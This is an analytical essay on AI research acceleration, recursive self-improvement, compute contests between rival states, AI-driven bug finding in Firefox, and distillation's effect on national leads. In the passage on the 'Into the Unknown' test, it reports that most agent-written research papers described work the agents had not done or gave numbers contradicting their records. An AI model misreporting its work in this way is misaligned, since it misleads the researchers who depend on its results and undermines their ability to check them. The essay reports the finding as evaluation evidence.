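In a simple model, research speed is proportional to compute raised to a power λ (lambda). Doubling the compute doubles the speed if λ is 1 and has no effect if λ is 0. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute might give a laboratory 1.9 times the research speed of a rival with equally capable models, because research can't be divided perfectly into parallel tasks. He doesn't give an exponent, but his figures imply that λ is ln 1.9/ln 3.5, or about 0.5. At that value, ten times the compute makes research about 3.2 times as fast, and doubling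 the speed takes four times the compute.

| Compute relative to a rival | Speed if λ = 0.3 | Speed if λ = 0.5 | Speed if λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 3.5 times | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 100 times | 4.0 | 10 | 25 |

Returns diminish in every column but never fall to zero. At λ = 0.5, a laboratory with ten times the compute does in one year what its rival does in a little over three. "More AI" here means more compute, divided sensibly between running agents and running their experiments. Adding agents without adding chips for their experiments should help much less.

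OpenAI's figures fit that expectation. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that the typical research employee's agent output rose 124-fold between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Naam, the number of experiments per researcher was only 1.6 times the 2025 average. Taken literally, the two numbers imply an exponent of about 0.1. That is surely too low an estimate of λ, since the typical researcher had hardly used agents at the start of the year, and 124 times very little may still be a modest amount. More experiments also don't necessarily mean better ones.

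Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, when both agent use and available compute had grown. It also reports that OpenAI expects compute could become a more important constraint as others ease. Once agents can write code for any experiment a researcher thinks of, the number of experiments that can be run depends on access to chips.

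### When improvement feeds on itself

Recursive self-improvement is AI research by AI systems that produces better AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term for a system that can design and develop its successor fully autonomously, and says the company hasn't reached that stage. Even with such a system, progress wouldn't necessarily accelerate without limit. A better model speeds up research, but the remaining improvements are harder to find, and whether progress keeps accelerating depends on which effect is larger.

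Suppose that each time a laboratory's AI doubles in research ability, research becomes s times as fast, but the next doubling takes h times as much research as the last. The next doubling then takes h/s times as long. Each doubling therefore takes less time than the one before if s is greater than h, and more time if s is smaller.

When λ is 0.5 and a doubling in ability is worth the same as a doubling in compute, s is √2, or about 1.41. The table shows two possible values of h, assuming that the first doubling takes a year and the laboratory gets no new chips.

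| Doubling | Months needed if h = 1.2 | Months needed if h = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 10 | 17 |
| Third | 9 | 24 |
| Fourth | 7 | 34 |
| Fifth | 6 | 48 |

With h at 1.2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than seven years. That can't happen, so some other limit would have to stop the growth, but ability might increase enormously first. With h at 2, help from AI delays the slowdown but doesn't prevent it. New chips could still keep progress going. At λ = 0.5, a laboratory whose compute grows fourfold a year doubles its research speed every year, even if its models contribute nothing.

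Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result. If λ were 0.2, s would be only 1.15, and the loop would fade even with h at 1.2. Doubling ability might also help more than doubling compute, because a model with better judgment wastes fewer experiments. In that case, s could be well above 1.41.

Naam estimates that the present loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. He points to how quickly gains shrink from one stage of the work to the next. OpenAI's engineers each shipped roughly seven times as much code, for example, but the number of experiments rose much less. He still expects AI to improve very fast by the standards of other technologies and eventually to reach autonomous self-improvement, but without the runaway growth that others predict.

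Part of the dispute is over how much faster research staff must work for AI progress to double. Naam quotes a document that Anthropic published with its Claude Mythos Preview model. In it, technical staff estimated their own productivity gain at about fourfold on average, and the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* finds the company's estimate very hard to believe. Its author guesses that speeding up the staff's work about fivefold would be enough, and reads a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as implying about eightfold.

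These estimates imply exponents like λ, but for labour instead of compute. Anthropic's 40-fold requirement implies an exponent of about 0.19, the AI Futures Project's model about 0.33 and Redwood's guess about 0.43. If staff worked four times as fast, progress would be 1.3 times as fast under Anthropic's exponent and 1.8 times as fast under Redwood's. Some of the difference may be a matter of definition, since people who report being four times as productive don't necessarily finish everything in a quarter of the time.

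### What the laboratories have measured

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since tried to measure the effect at Anthropic directly, using internal data from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it found that the company was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80 percent of the increase to AI use, though with a lot of uncertainty. On those figures, AI use alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

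The result is hard for outsiders to judge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The index behind the 1.9 consists of tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the improvement on other tasks. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast.

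OpenAI's data suggest a much smaller acceleration. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of an Epoch AI index. That is about 1.2 times Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, although the two figures cover different periods and may not be strictly comparable.

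A survey of 101 people in OpenAI's research organisation points to a similar number. The company asked what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute. If λ is 0.5, losing 30 percent of compute cuts research speed by about 16 percent, so the trade breaks even if the agents make research about 1.2 times as fast. The agreement could be a coincidence, and the answers depend on what people can do in three months. In a separate question, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of the team's headcount.

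In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz takes METR's finding as a sign that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, and stresses that METR saw no clear bottleneck. METR reported no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would greatly slow progress over the next 12 months, but it said it wasn't confident in that conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation.

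Naam wrote before METR published, and a near-doubling at one leading company is more acceleration than his evidence from OpenAI would suggest. But it doesn't refute him, because one increase in speed shows only that AI helps with research, which he accepts. To find out whether s is greater than h, researchers would need to check, over several generations of models, whether improvements keep arriving sooner after allowing for new chips. METR compared only two periods.

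The answer affects how much a government should value compute. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a scenario from Anthropic in which AI fully improves itself and only compute limits the pace. A state with many more chips than its rival could then use them directly to improve its AI faster. If the loop fades, additional chips still speed up research as long as λ is above zero, but the leader's AI never reaches a point where its progress keeps accelerating by itself.

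### Tasks that nobody can easily check

Anthropic has also estimated how much of its research Claude leads. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular reports on this share. Mint reports that the share was 26 percent in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. To estimate it, Anthropic searched internal records such as Slack messages and graded the work on a scale devised by Epoch AI. At the "leads" level, the model completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. Claude either led or collaborated closely with people in more than 90 percent of the work, but it never chose a problem and carried the solution through to deployment by itself.

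OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. The rate varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

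By Amdahl's law, the low rates matter most. If agents did half of a laboratory's work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the laboratory would work only twice as fast, however many agents it added. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* uses the same argument to explain why even very capable agents might not lead to explosive progress. It suggests that the hardest part to automate may be research in which nobody can quickly tell whether an approach is working.

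They tested this by giving agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and access to chips. The papers' original authors reviewed the results as if for a conference. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the main model was Claude Opus 4.8 and that the results scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections. The agents read the literature and ran hundreds of experiments without help. They also proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but abandoned them based on poor data and never fundamentally changed course.

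Neither agent spent even half of its $3,000 budget. One stopped seven hours early, after its own automated reviews had repeatedly rated its paper unacceptable. A larger budget for computation would therefore have done little to improve their work. The experiment was small, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and might have favoured their own approach. A reader also pointed out that the software around the model, which manages its time and calls in reviewers, could have caused some of the failures.

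A larger test produced a similar result. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), scientists at US national laboratories supplied unpublished research directions in fields such as plasma physics and materials science, along with conditions that a good follow-up paper would have to meet. Nine frontier agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

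If each attempt had a 1 percent chance of success, 135 independent attempts would all fail about a quarter of the time, so the test can't show that p is zero. It does suggest that relying on repetition would take a lot of work. At 1 percent, an owner would need about 300 papers to be fairly sure of getting a good one, and experts would then have to find it among the rest, many with invented results.

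In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They criticise most tests of progress towards recursive self-improvement for covering only verifiable tasks. METR's figure for Anthropic has the same weakness. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers no, based on early evidence from an Epoch AI test called InnovationEval.

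The gap could still close through better models. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment on choosing the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent the following April. At OpenAI, staff still credit people with most of the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, two of its most advanced models. But one researcher who works on the early stage of training said an agent had suggested important ideas. Another still felt better than the models at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

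## When rivals' AI systems work against each other

A rival can make its computer networks harder to attack by buying more chips and using them to run AI copies that look for intruders, but it can't make a mathematical problem harder this way. A thousand attacking copies might easily overwhelm 100 defending copies and achieve nothing against 10,000. So a state can't work out how much AI is enough for such a contest without knowing what the other side has.

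### The contest formula

Economists often assume that the ratio between the two sides decides such contests. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, took a formula that Gordon Tullock had devised for competition over economic privileges and applied it to wars, lawsuits and election campaigns. If two sides commit quantities a and b, the first side's chance of winning is

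aᵐ/(aᵐ + bᵐ)

The exponent m sets how much a larger quantity helps. *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (Hirshleifer, 2000) calls it the decisiveness parameter. The table gives the stronger side's chance of winning.

| Stronger side to weaker side | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 to 1 | 59% | 67% | 80% |
| 9 to 1 | 75% | 90% | 99% |
| 18 to 1 | 81% | 95% | 99.7% |

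The United States has roughly nine times as much compute as China. If only the stronger side doubles its AI from that ratio, its chance of winning rises by six percentage points when m is 0.5 and by less than one when m is 2. A leader can therefore reach a point where more AI barely improves its chance of winning, but only while its rival's AI doesn't grow. If the weaker side triples its AI instead, with m at 2, its chance of winning rises from about 1 percent to 10 percent.

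If both sides double their spending on AI, their odds stay the same, but each may still have good reason to spend more. Suppose two equal rivals compete for a prize worth $100 million, and m is 1. Once each spends $25 million on AI, neither can gain by spending more or less. Each wins half the time, so it expects $50 million in winnings, or $25 million after costs. They would have the same odds if each spent $1, but then either could make itself almost certain to win by spending $1 million.

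For values of m up to 2, each of two equal rivals spends m/4 of the prize's value. At m = 2, each spends $50 million, which is as much as it expects to win. The price of a copy doesn't affect this result. If the price halves, each side buys twice as many copies, spends the same amount and wins as often as before. Extra AI can therefore be worth buying for each side even if the two together gain nothing from it. Cheap copies don't end the competition, and a state that stopped buying would start to lose.

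All this assumes that only the ratio between the two sides matters. Hirshleifer also proposed a formula based on the difference between them, in which a side with a units beats a side with b units with probability 1/(1 + e^(k(b − a))), where k plays a role similar to m's. With k at 0.04, a side with 90 units beats a side with 10 about 96 percent of the time. If both double, the gap grows from 80 units to 160 and the larger side wins 99.8 percent of the time, so growth on both sides favours the leader. A side that commits nothing also keeps some chance of success, so two rivals may both decide not to compete, which never happens under the ratio formula.

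Hirshleifer thought the ratio formula suited open battlefields where both sides are well informed, and the difference formula suited conflicts with refuges, poor information and tired winners. Conflict between AI systems could resemble either, depending, for instance, on whether the target is a public website or a network with no outside connection, which is a refuge. Any value of m for such conflicts would be a guess.

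### When numbers count by their square

Numbers can also make up for quality, or fail to. During the First World War, the engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how quickly two forces would destroy each other. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, starts with aimed fire, in which every unit can pick out an enemy and shoot at it. If R red units each destroy r enemies per hour, and G green units each destroy g, then

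dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR

It follows that rR² − gG² stays constant throughout the battle, so a side's strength is its units' effectiveness times the square of their number. In MacKay's example, red has twice as many units as green, but green's units are three times as effective. Red wins because 2² is greater than 3. But if green can split red in half and fight the halves one at a time, green wins with nearly 60 percent of its units left.

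In hand-to-hand fighting, or when gunners shell an area without seeing their targets, a force's strength grows only in proportion to its numbers. Green would then win even against the whole red force, since three is more than two. Under this linear law, a force outnumbered 9 to 1 would need units nine times as effective to match its opponent. Under the square law, it would need units 81 times as effective.

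Lanchester's exponent determines how much quality it takes to offset numbers, while m in the contest formula determines how often the stronger side loses. The square law is therefore not the contest formula with m = 2. In Lanchester's equations the stronger side always wins, so Hirshleifer treats them as the limit of his formula as m becomes infinite.

Neither law fits real battles well. MacKay reports an analysis of many battles in which the best fit implies an exponent of about 0.7. With that exponent, the outnumbered force would need units only 4.7 times as effective. However, the best fits for individual battles vary enormously. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) attributes the poor match with particular battles to chance.

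For AI, the laws are most relevant to weapons that destroy each other, such as drones. A large swarm benefits from the square law only if most of its drones can reach the enemy at once. Copies in data centres mostly don't destroy one another. A copy that repairs a flaw in a program makes attacks harder but leaves the attacking copies running, so conflict over software needs a different model.

### Why growth may help attackers first and defenders later

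*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. One of its models concerns zero days, which are software flaws unknown to the program's developers and users. An attacker can use a flaw only if the defender hasn't found it too.

Suppose a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender independently finds D. The attacker can then expect A × (1 − D/N) usable flaws. The table applies this formula to a program with 100 flaws.

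| Flaws the attacker finds | Usable if the defender searches as hard | Usable if the defender searches nine times as hard |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 25 | 19 | 0 |
| 50 | 25 | 0 |
| 75 | 19 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides search equally hard, growth at first helps the attacker, because each side has found only a few flaws and they are rarely the same ones. Once each side has found more than 50 of the 100 flaws, growth helps the defender, because it has missed few flaws that the attacker could find. Unlike in the contest formula, doubling both sides changes the outcome here, because the number of flaws is finite. A defender who has found all 100 has also reached true saturation and gains nothing from further searching, however many copies the attacker runs.

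Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. When armies are small, the defender leaves gaps along its border, and the invader can concentrate its troops there. As both armies grow, the invader can at first send more troops through the gaps, but eventually the defender has enough to hold the whole line. The pattern arises when a fully defended point is safe, the defender has enough resources to fully defend every point, and the attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point. They thought drone swarms might meet these conditions but missile defence probably doesn't.

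How much each side has to spend depends on how large an advantage defence has. In the model from *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states do best when defence has a large advantage, because modest forces are then enough to deter attack. They do worst when attackers have a middling advantage, because peace requires heavy spending and any wars are large.

The software model assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe raise the possibility that highly optimised tools will find the same flaws more often than people do, which would favour the defender. Two states running copies of the same AI model would be an extreme case. A better AI model favours the attacker if only the attacker has it. If the defender's AI model can recognise only 80 of the 100 flaws, no number of copies will find the other 20, and an attacker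 whose model can recognise them can find and use them.

### Firefox as a test

Developers of the web browser Firefox, for example, fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found 271 of those 423. Outsiders reported another 41, and Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself, about two-thirds of them with Mythos Preview or other AI models.

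An earlier search had found far fewer. Two weeks of work with Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports and found 22 security flaws, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). The better model doesn't explain the whole increase, since Mozilla had meanwhile built software that let models test suspected flaws and had set many copies to work on different files. The effort also still needed people to fix each bug properly, and over 100 of them contributed code.

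Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity and 80 as moderate. Firefox has several layers of protection, so even a high-severity flaw usually has to be combined with others to take over a computer. Mozilla's records also show that many attempts by the models failed because of an earlier change to the browser's design. Such changes reduce the number of usable flaws without anyone having to find each one.

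TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) quotes Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, as concluding that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively". In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, he expects defenders to get past the peak of attackers' advantage and find all the remaining flaws.

Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi*, a Turkish report, counts 167 flaws fixed in the Firefox version released on 27 October, 108 of them of high severity. OpenAI had reported 41 of the 167. In November, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that another of its models had found 81 flaws, though some of these may be among those already fixed in October.

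The fall from 271 flaws in one April release to 167 in an October release doesn't show that the stock of undiscovered flaws is shrinking. Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory bug it finds, instead of grouping them, and has released new versions more often since September (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*). The models and the search effort have also changed. A falling count would be good evidence of depletion only if the same model kept searching equally hard.

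Comparing two independent searches would tell us more about how many flaws a program has. If one search finds 100 flaws and the other finds 50, 25 of which the first also found, then the first search probably found half of all the flaws, and the program had about 200. We can't make this estimate from Mozilla's published totals because Mozilla removes duplicates as reports come in. The estimate would be too low if both searches used similar models, which tend to find and miss the same flaws.

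Programmers also keep adding flaws. If they add 20 a month and defenders find half of all the flaws present each month, the number left after each search settles at 20. If defenders find 90 percent, it settles at about two. More or better searching lowers the number but never to zero, and a single leftover flaw may be valuable to an attacker. Mozilla said in May that it hadn't found all the old bugs, and that it planned to have AI check each code change as developers made it. Preventing new flaws this way may eventually matter more than finding old ones.

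So far, Firefox's experience supports the more optimistic half of the theory. Defenders used AI to find hundreds of flaws, and Mozilla mentioned no attacks using the flaws listed in its October bulletin. But Firefox has a dedicated security team and early access to the best models. A small company with old software and no security staff may still be at the stage where growth helps the attacker.

### From a fix to a protected computer

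Finding a flaw protects users only once they install the fix. Until everyone has updated, a period known as the patch gap, the defender's discovery can also help attackers. Firefox's code is public, so an attacker can study the fix and work out what was wrong.

Epoch AI tested the danger with GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The model successfully attacked six versions of Firefox in a laboratory, Thomas reports in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*. Astera's *ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась находить и использовать уязвимости Firefox* puts the time needed at 12 to 48 hours and the computing cost of a trial at about $1,000. The test also relied on a flaw that Mozilla didn't know about then and has since fixed, so the published fixes alone may not have been enough for the attack to work.

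Suppose that each day, half of the users who haven't installed an update do so. An attack that is ready 12 hours after a fix appears can still reach 71 percent of users, and one that takes 48 hours can reach 25 percent. More copies of the defending AI wouldn't change those figures, but faster installation would. A state with far less compute than its rival could also afford thousands of attempts at $1,000 each.

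Mozilla already keeps some tests secret until users have the fix. It now plans to stagger certain fixes so that attackers get fewer clues about several layers of protection at once. But browsers are the easy case because they can update themselves. An operator may have to shut down a factory or a power station to update its control software, and may prefer to wait months.

### Several defenders for every attacker

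Parrack argues that even if American and Chinese models were about equally good, nine times the compute would let the United States assign several AI defenders to every Chinese AI attacker and still outnumber China everywhere else. The arithmetic is right. If the United States can run 900 copies and China 100, and China uses 50 to attack, the United States can assign four defenders to each attacker. That takes 200 copies and leaves 700 against China's other 50, a ratio of 14 to 1.

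But defenders usually have to guard particular places, and the attacker chooses which one to attack. Suppose the United States has 100 separate networks that each need their own guards. Spreading all 900 copies evenly puts nine on each network and leaves none for other work. If the 50 attackers concentrate on one network, they outnumber its guards by more than five to one, and the guards would win 15 percent of the time by the contest formula with m = 1. To have four defenders for every attacker on every network, the United States would need 20,000 copies.

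The defender does much better if copies can move. Software can start running on another network within seconds, so a central reserve of 200 copies could join the nine guards on whichever network was attacked. This works only if someone notices the attack in time and the network's owner lets the reserve in. Many American networks belong to companies, hospitals and local governments that have made no arrangement to do so.

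Defenders gain even more when the networks use the same software. Two hundred copies that find and fix flaws in a shared browser protect all 100 networks at once, if everyone installs the fixes. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a defender who searches nine times as hard as the attacker never leaves more than about three usable flaws out of 100, whereas one who only matches the attacker's effort may leave 25. Software written for a single power station needs its own search, and the fixes protect nothing else. Parrack's claim is therefore more convincing for widely used programs that update themselves than for old or specialised systems.

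Errors also tend to hurt defenders more than attackers. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) warns that unreliable AI favours attackers, especially those willing to accept collateral damage. If a defending copy mistakenly disconnects a hospital, it causes disruption that the attacker may have wanted, whereas an attacking copy that makes a mistake can often try again.

The number of copies may matter less if one side has a better model. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* describes two possible outcomes. AI might find and fix every flaw before attackers find it, which would make cyberwar less important, or the owner of the best model might be able to hack anyone who defends with a weaker one. In the second case, 900 copies of a weaker model might not stop 100 copies of a better one, just as a model can't solve a problem beyond its abilities however many times it tries. The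 Firefox example doesn't show which outcome is more likely, because Firefox's developers have had access to some of the best models.

### Copies that need machines

Outside computer networks, AI needs physical equipment to act. A copy can choose a target, but it needs a sensor to see the target and a drone or missile to hit it. Suppose one copy can direct ten drones. A state with 9,000 copies and 3,000 drones can use only 300 of its copies. A rival with 1,000 copies and 6,000 equally good drones can use 600 copies and fly twice as many drones. Under Lanchester's square law, the rival's force would be four times as strong despite having one-ninth as many copies.

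China may be better placed to build such equipment. According to The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, the country accounts for 54 percent of the world's industrial robot installations. That figure is a poor guide to how many drones China could produce in a war, but it suggests that the American advantage in compute doesn't extend to factories.

Armed forces also have to learn to use what they buy. Anthropic says that China's military is already acquiring DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and that a government could field a new model's abilities within weeks. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that armed forces take years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage. Both claims can be true, because an army that already has thousands of connected drones could update their software in weeks, while one without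 drones would first have to order them, train people to use them and change its plans.

American artillery production shows how slowly physical supply can grow. ChinaTalk's *Economic Security Megapod* discusses an expansion that cost $6 billion over four years and still didn't produce enough. Part of the problem is that a government has to pay for idle factories and trained workers in peacetime to be able to produce shells quickly in a war, and democracies dislike paying for capacity they may never use. AI might help to design a better factory, but someone still has to build it and supply it with materials.

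Missile defence has a similar problem. Suppose a state faces 100 missiles and fires one interceptor at each, with an 80 percent chance of a hit. Twenty missiles get through. If both sides double their numbers, 40 get through, so growth on both sides favours the attacker. If better AI guidance raised the hit rate to 90 percent, only ten of the original 100 would get through. But if the state had only 50 interceptors, 55 missiles would get through even with the better guidance, because 50 would have no interceptor fired at them and five of the interceptors would miss. Running more copies of the AI would not stop the 50 missiles without interceptors, and building more interceptors could take years.

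## How long a lead lasts when rivals can copy it

Copies of a better model can defeat a much larger number of copies of a weaker one, but only until the rival has a model just as good. Chinese laboratories have usually matched American models in less than a year, with a small fraction of the compute. If they do this mainly by copying, a state that builds better AI also improves its rival's AI a few months later.

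### What a rival can copy

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, lets a follower avoid the most expensive part of the leader's work. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American companies now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, in which a model tries many ways of solving a problem and learns from those that succeed. A follower can skip this trial and error and train on the solutions. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent.

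Chinese companies distil on a much larger scale than that. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that Anthropic had accused three of them of using over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million interactions. By September, Anthropic had counted over 180 million messages from five companies in five months. American companies also routinely distil each other's models, according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026).

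Distillation copies a model's answers to the questions the follower thinks to ask, but not its weights or training data. A White House memo of April 2026 conceded that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". They may also lack the original's safeguards, as Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) warns. The benefits are uneven, but Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds that they can be massive for a skill the follower has no good way to train on its own. Software seems to be a favourite target. ChinaTalk reports that about 13 million of the first 16 million interactions came from one company, MiniMax, which concentrated on agentic coding.

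American companies have begun to resist copying. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says its measures have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. A 90 percent cut from 180 million messages would leave 18 million, slightly more than the total that alarmed Anthropic in February. A 99 percent cut would leave 1.8 million, still more than twice the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment, though matching a frontier model takes far more data than improving a small one. Chinese developers can also buy access through resellers. When an agent writes software on a customer's machine, the customer has to see the code and commands, even if the reasoning is hidden.

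A rival that steals a model's weights gets the whole model, including abilities that nobody would have thought to ask about. But it still needs chips to run the model, which soon falls behind newer ones. A state that stole the best model once a year and did nothing to improve it would be six months behind on average, which is roughly where China is without stealing any. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* defends a scenario in which China steals both weights and algorithmic secrets and still trails by three to six months through 2028, because it lacks compute.

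When a developer publishes its model's weights, anyone can copy them without stealing them. The best downloadable models are now Chinese, so open release currently helps other countries, small companies and criminals more than it helps China. Compute remains a barrier even when the weights are free. CFR's *The latest in U.S.-China AI competition* notes that Kimi K3, a powerful Chinese model, is free to download but needs advanced chips to run, most of which are American.

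Followers also benefit from other laboratories' ideas and from falling prices. Researchers read each other's papers and blog posts, and a laboratory that knows a technique works can skip the failed experiments that came before it. Leading laboratories pay a premium for new datasets and practice tasks, and suppliers often sell the same material months later for much less. ChinaTalk calls all these advantages "drafting", after the way cyclists ride behind one another to reduce wind resistance. Drafting helps followers get more out of each chip, but they still have to obtain the chips.

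### What a doubling of compute buys

The top American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to an Institute for Progress analysis reported by ChinaTalk. The institute estimates that this advantage alone should put the American laboratories about 13 months ahead, based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past. It also estimates, partly from DeepSeek's distillation experiments, that distillation lets Chinese laboratories make up about 6.5 of those months.

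Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of the ratio is worth 13/4, or 3.25 months:

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio)

By this rule, distillation is worth two doublings, so 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

Doubling every 3.25 months means growing about 13-fold a year, far faster than any laboratory's supply of chips. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, so better methods would have to supply the remaining factor of about three. On this reading, the rule assumes that Chinese laboratories have methods as good as the American ones and trail only because they have fewer chips. If they were worse at finding new methods, as one might expect of laboratories that can run fewer experiments, the gap in compute would produce a lead of more than 13 months. The lead also depends on the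 compute ratio used, and at 9 to 1, the estimate for the two countries as a whole, the rule gives only about ten months.

Suppose the leader has 1.6 million chips and its rival has 100,000. The leader has to buy another 1.6 million to extend its lead by 3.25 months. When it had only 100,000 chips, another 100,000 would have gained it the same 3.25 months. Each extra chip therefore adds much less to the lead as the leader's total grows, though it always adds something.

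Taking chips away from the rival is much more efficient than buying more. If the rival lost half of its 100,000 chips, the lead would grow by 3.25 months, as much as if the leader bought 1.6 million chips. Ending distillation would add 6.5 months, which the leader could otherwise get only by buying 4.8 million chips. If enforcement works, a government that cares about its lead should therefore spend its next dollar on enforcement rather than on another data centre.

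The table applies the rule to other ratios. ChinaTalk describes the 6.5 months that distillation recovers as half of the lead. When the ratio changes, assuming that distillation always recovers 6.5 months gives a different answer from assuming that it always recovers half of the lead.

| Compute ratio | Lead without distillation (months) | Lead if distillation wins back 6.5 months | Lead if distillation wins back half |
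|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 6.5 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 8 to 1 | 9.8 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| 16 to 1 | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 32 to 1 | 16.3 | 9.8 | 8.1 |
| 64 to 1 | 19.5 | 13 | 9.8 |

The last column seems more realistic for large leads, because a follower that is further behind has more to copy. In that case each doubling adds only about 1.6 months, and half of what the leader gains by accumulating compute goes to its rival.

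The estimate for distillation is less certain than the one for compute because there is little public evidence to base it on. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, quoted in Hindustan Times, gives a similar figure. He thinks a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) disagrees. It accepts that a frontier model's outputs give a new model a very good start in reasoning, but argues that they are not the main source of Chinese progress and that losing them would not slow that progress much.

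ChinaTalk's own adjustments are hard to reconcile with a 13-month compute advantage. It suspects that drafting is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months in total. It also adds two months to the measured lead of about seven, because American labs often keep their best models internal before release. But if compute gives 13 months and the true lead is nine, all forms of copying together reduce the lead by only four. For copying to reduce it by 6.5 months, compute would have to give at least 15.5. At least one of these numbers is probably wrong by a couple of months, which is a large error for a lead of this size.

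### Why measured gaps disagree

Model tests don't depend on assumptions about compute, but their results also vary. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December 2026.

Those figures measure different gaps. Epoch AI compares two countries and averages over a long period, while Raschka compares downloadable models with closed ones on a single day. Not all downloadable models are Chinese; the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A single-day comparison can also mislead, because a follower looks closest just after it releases a model and falls further behind with each release by the leader.

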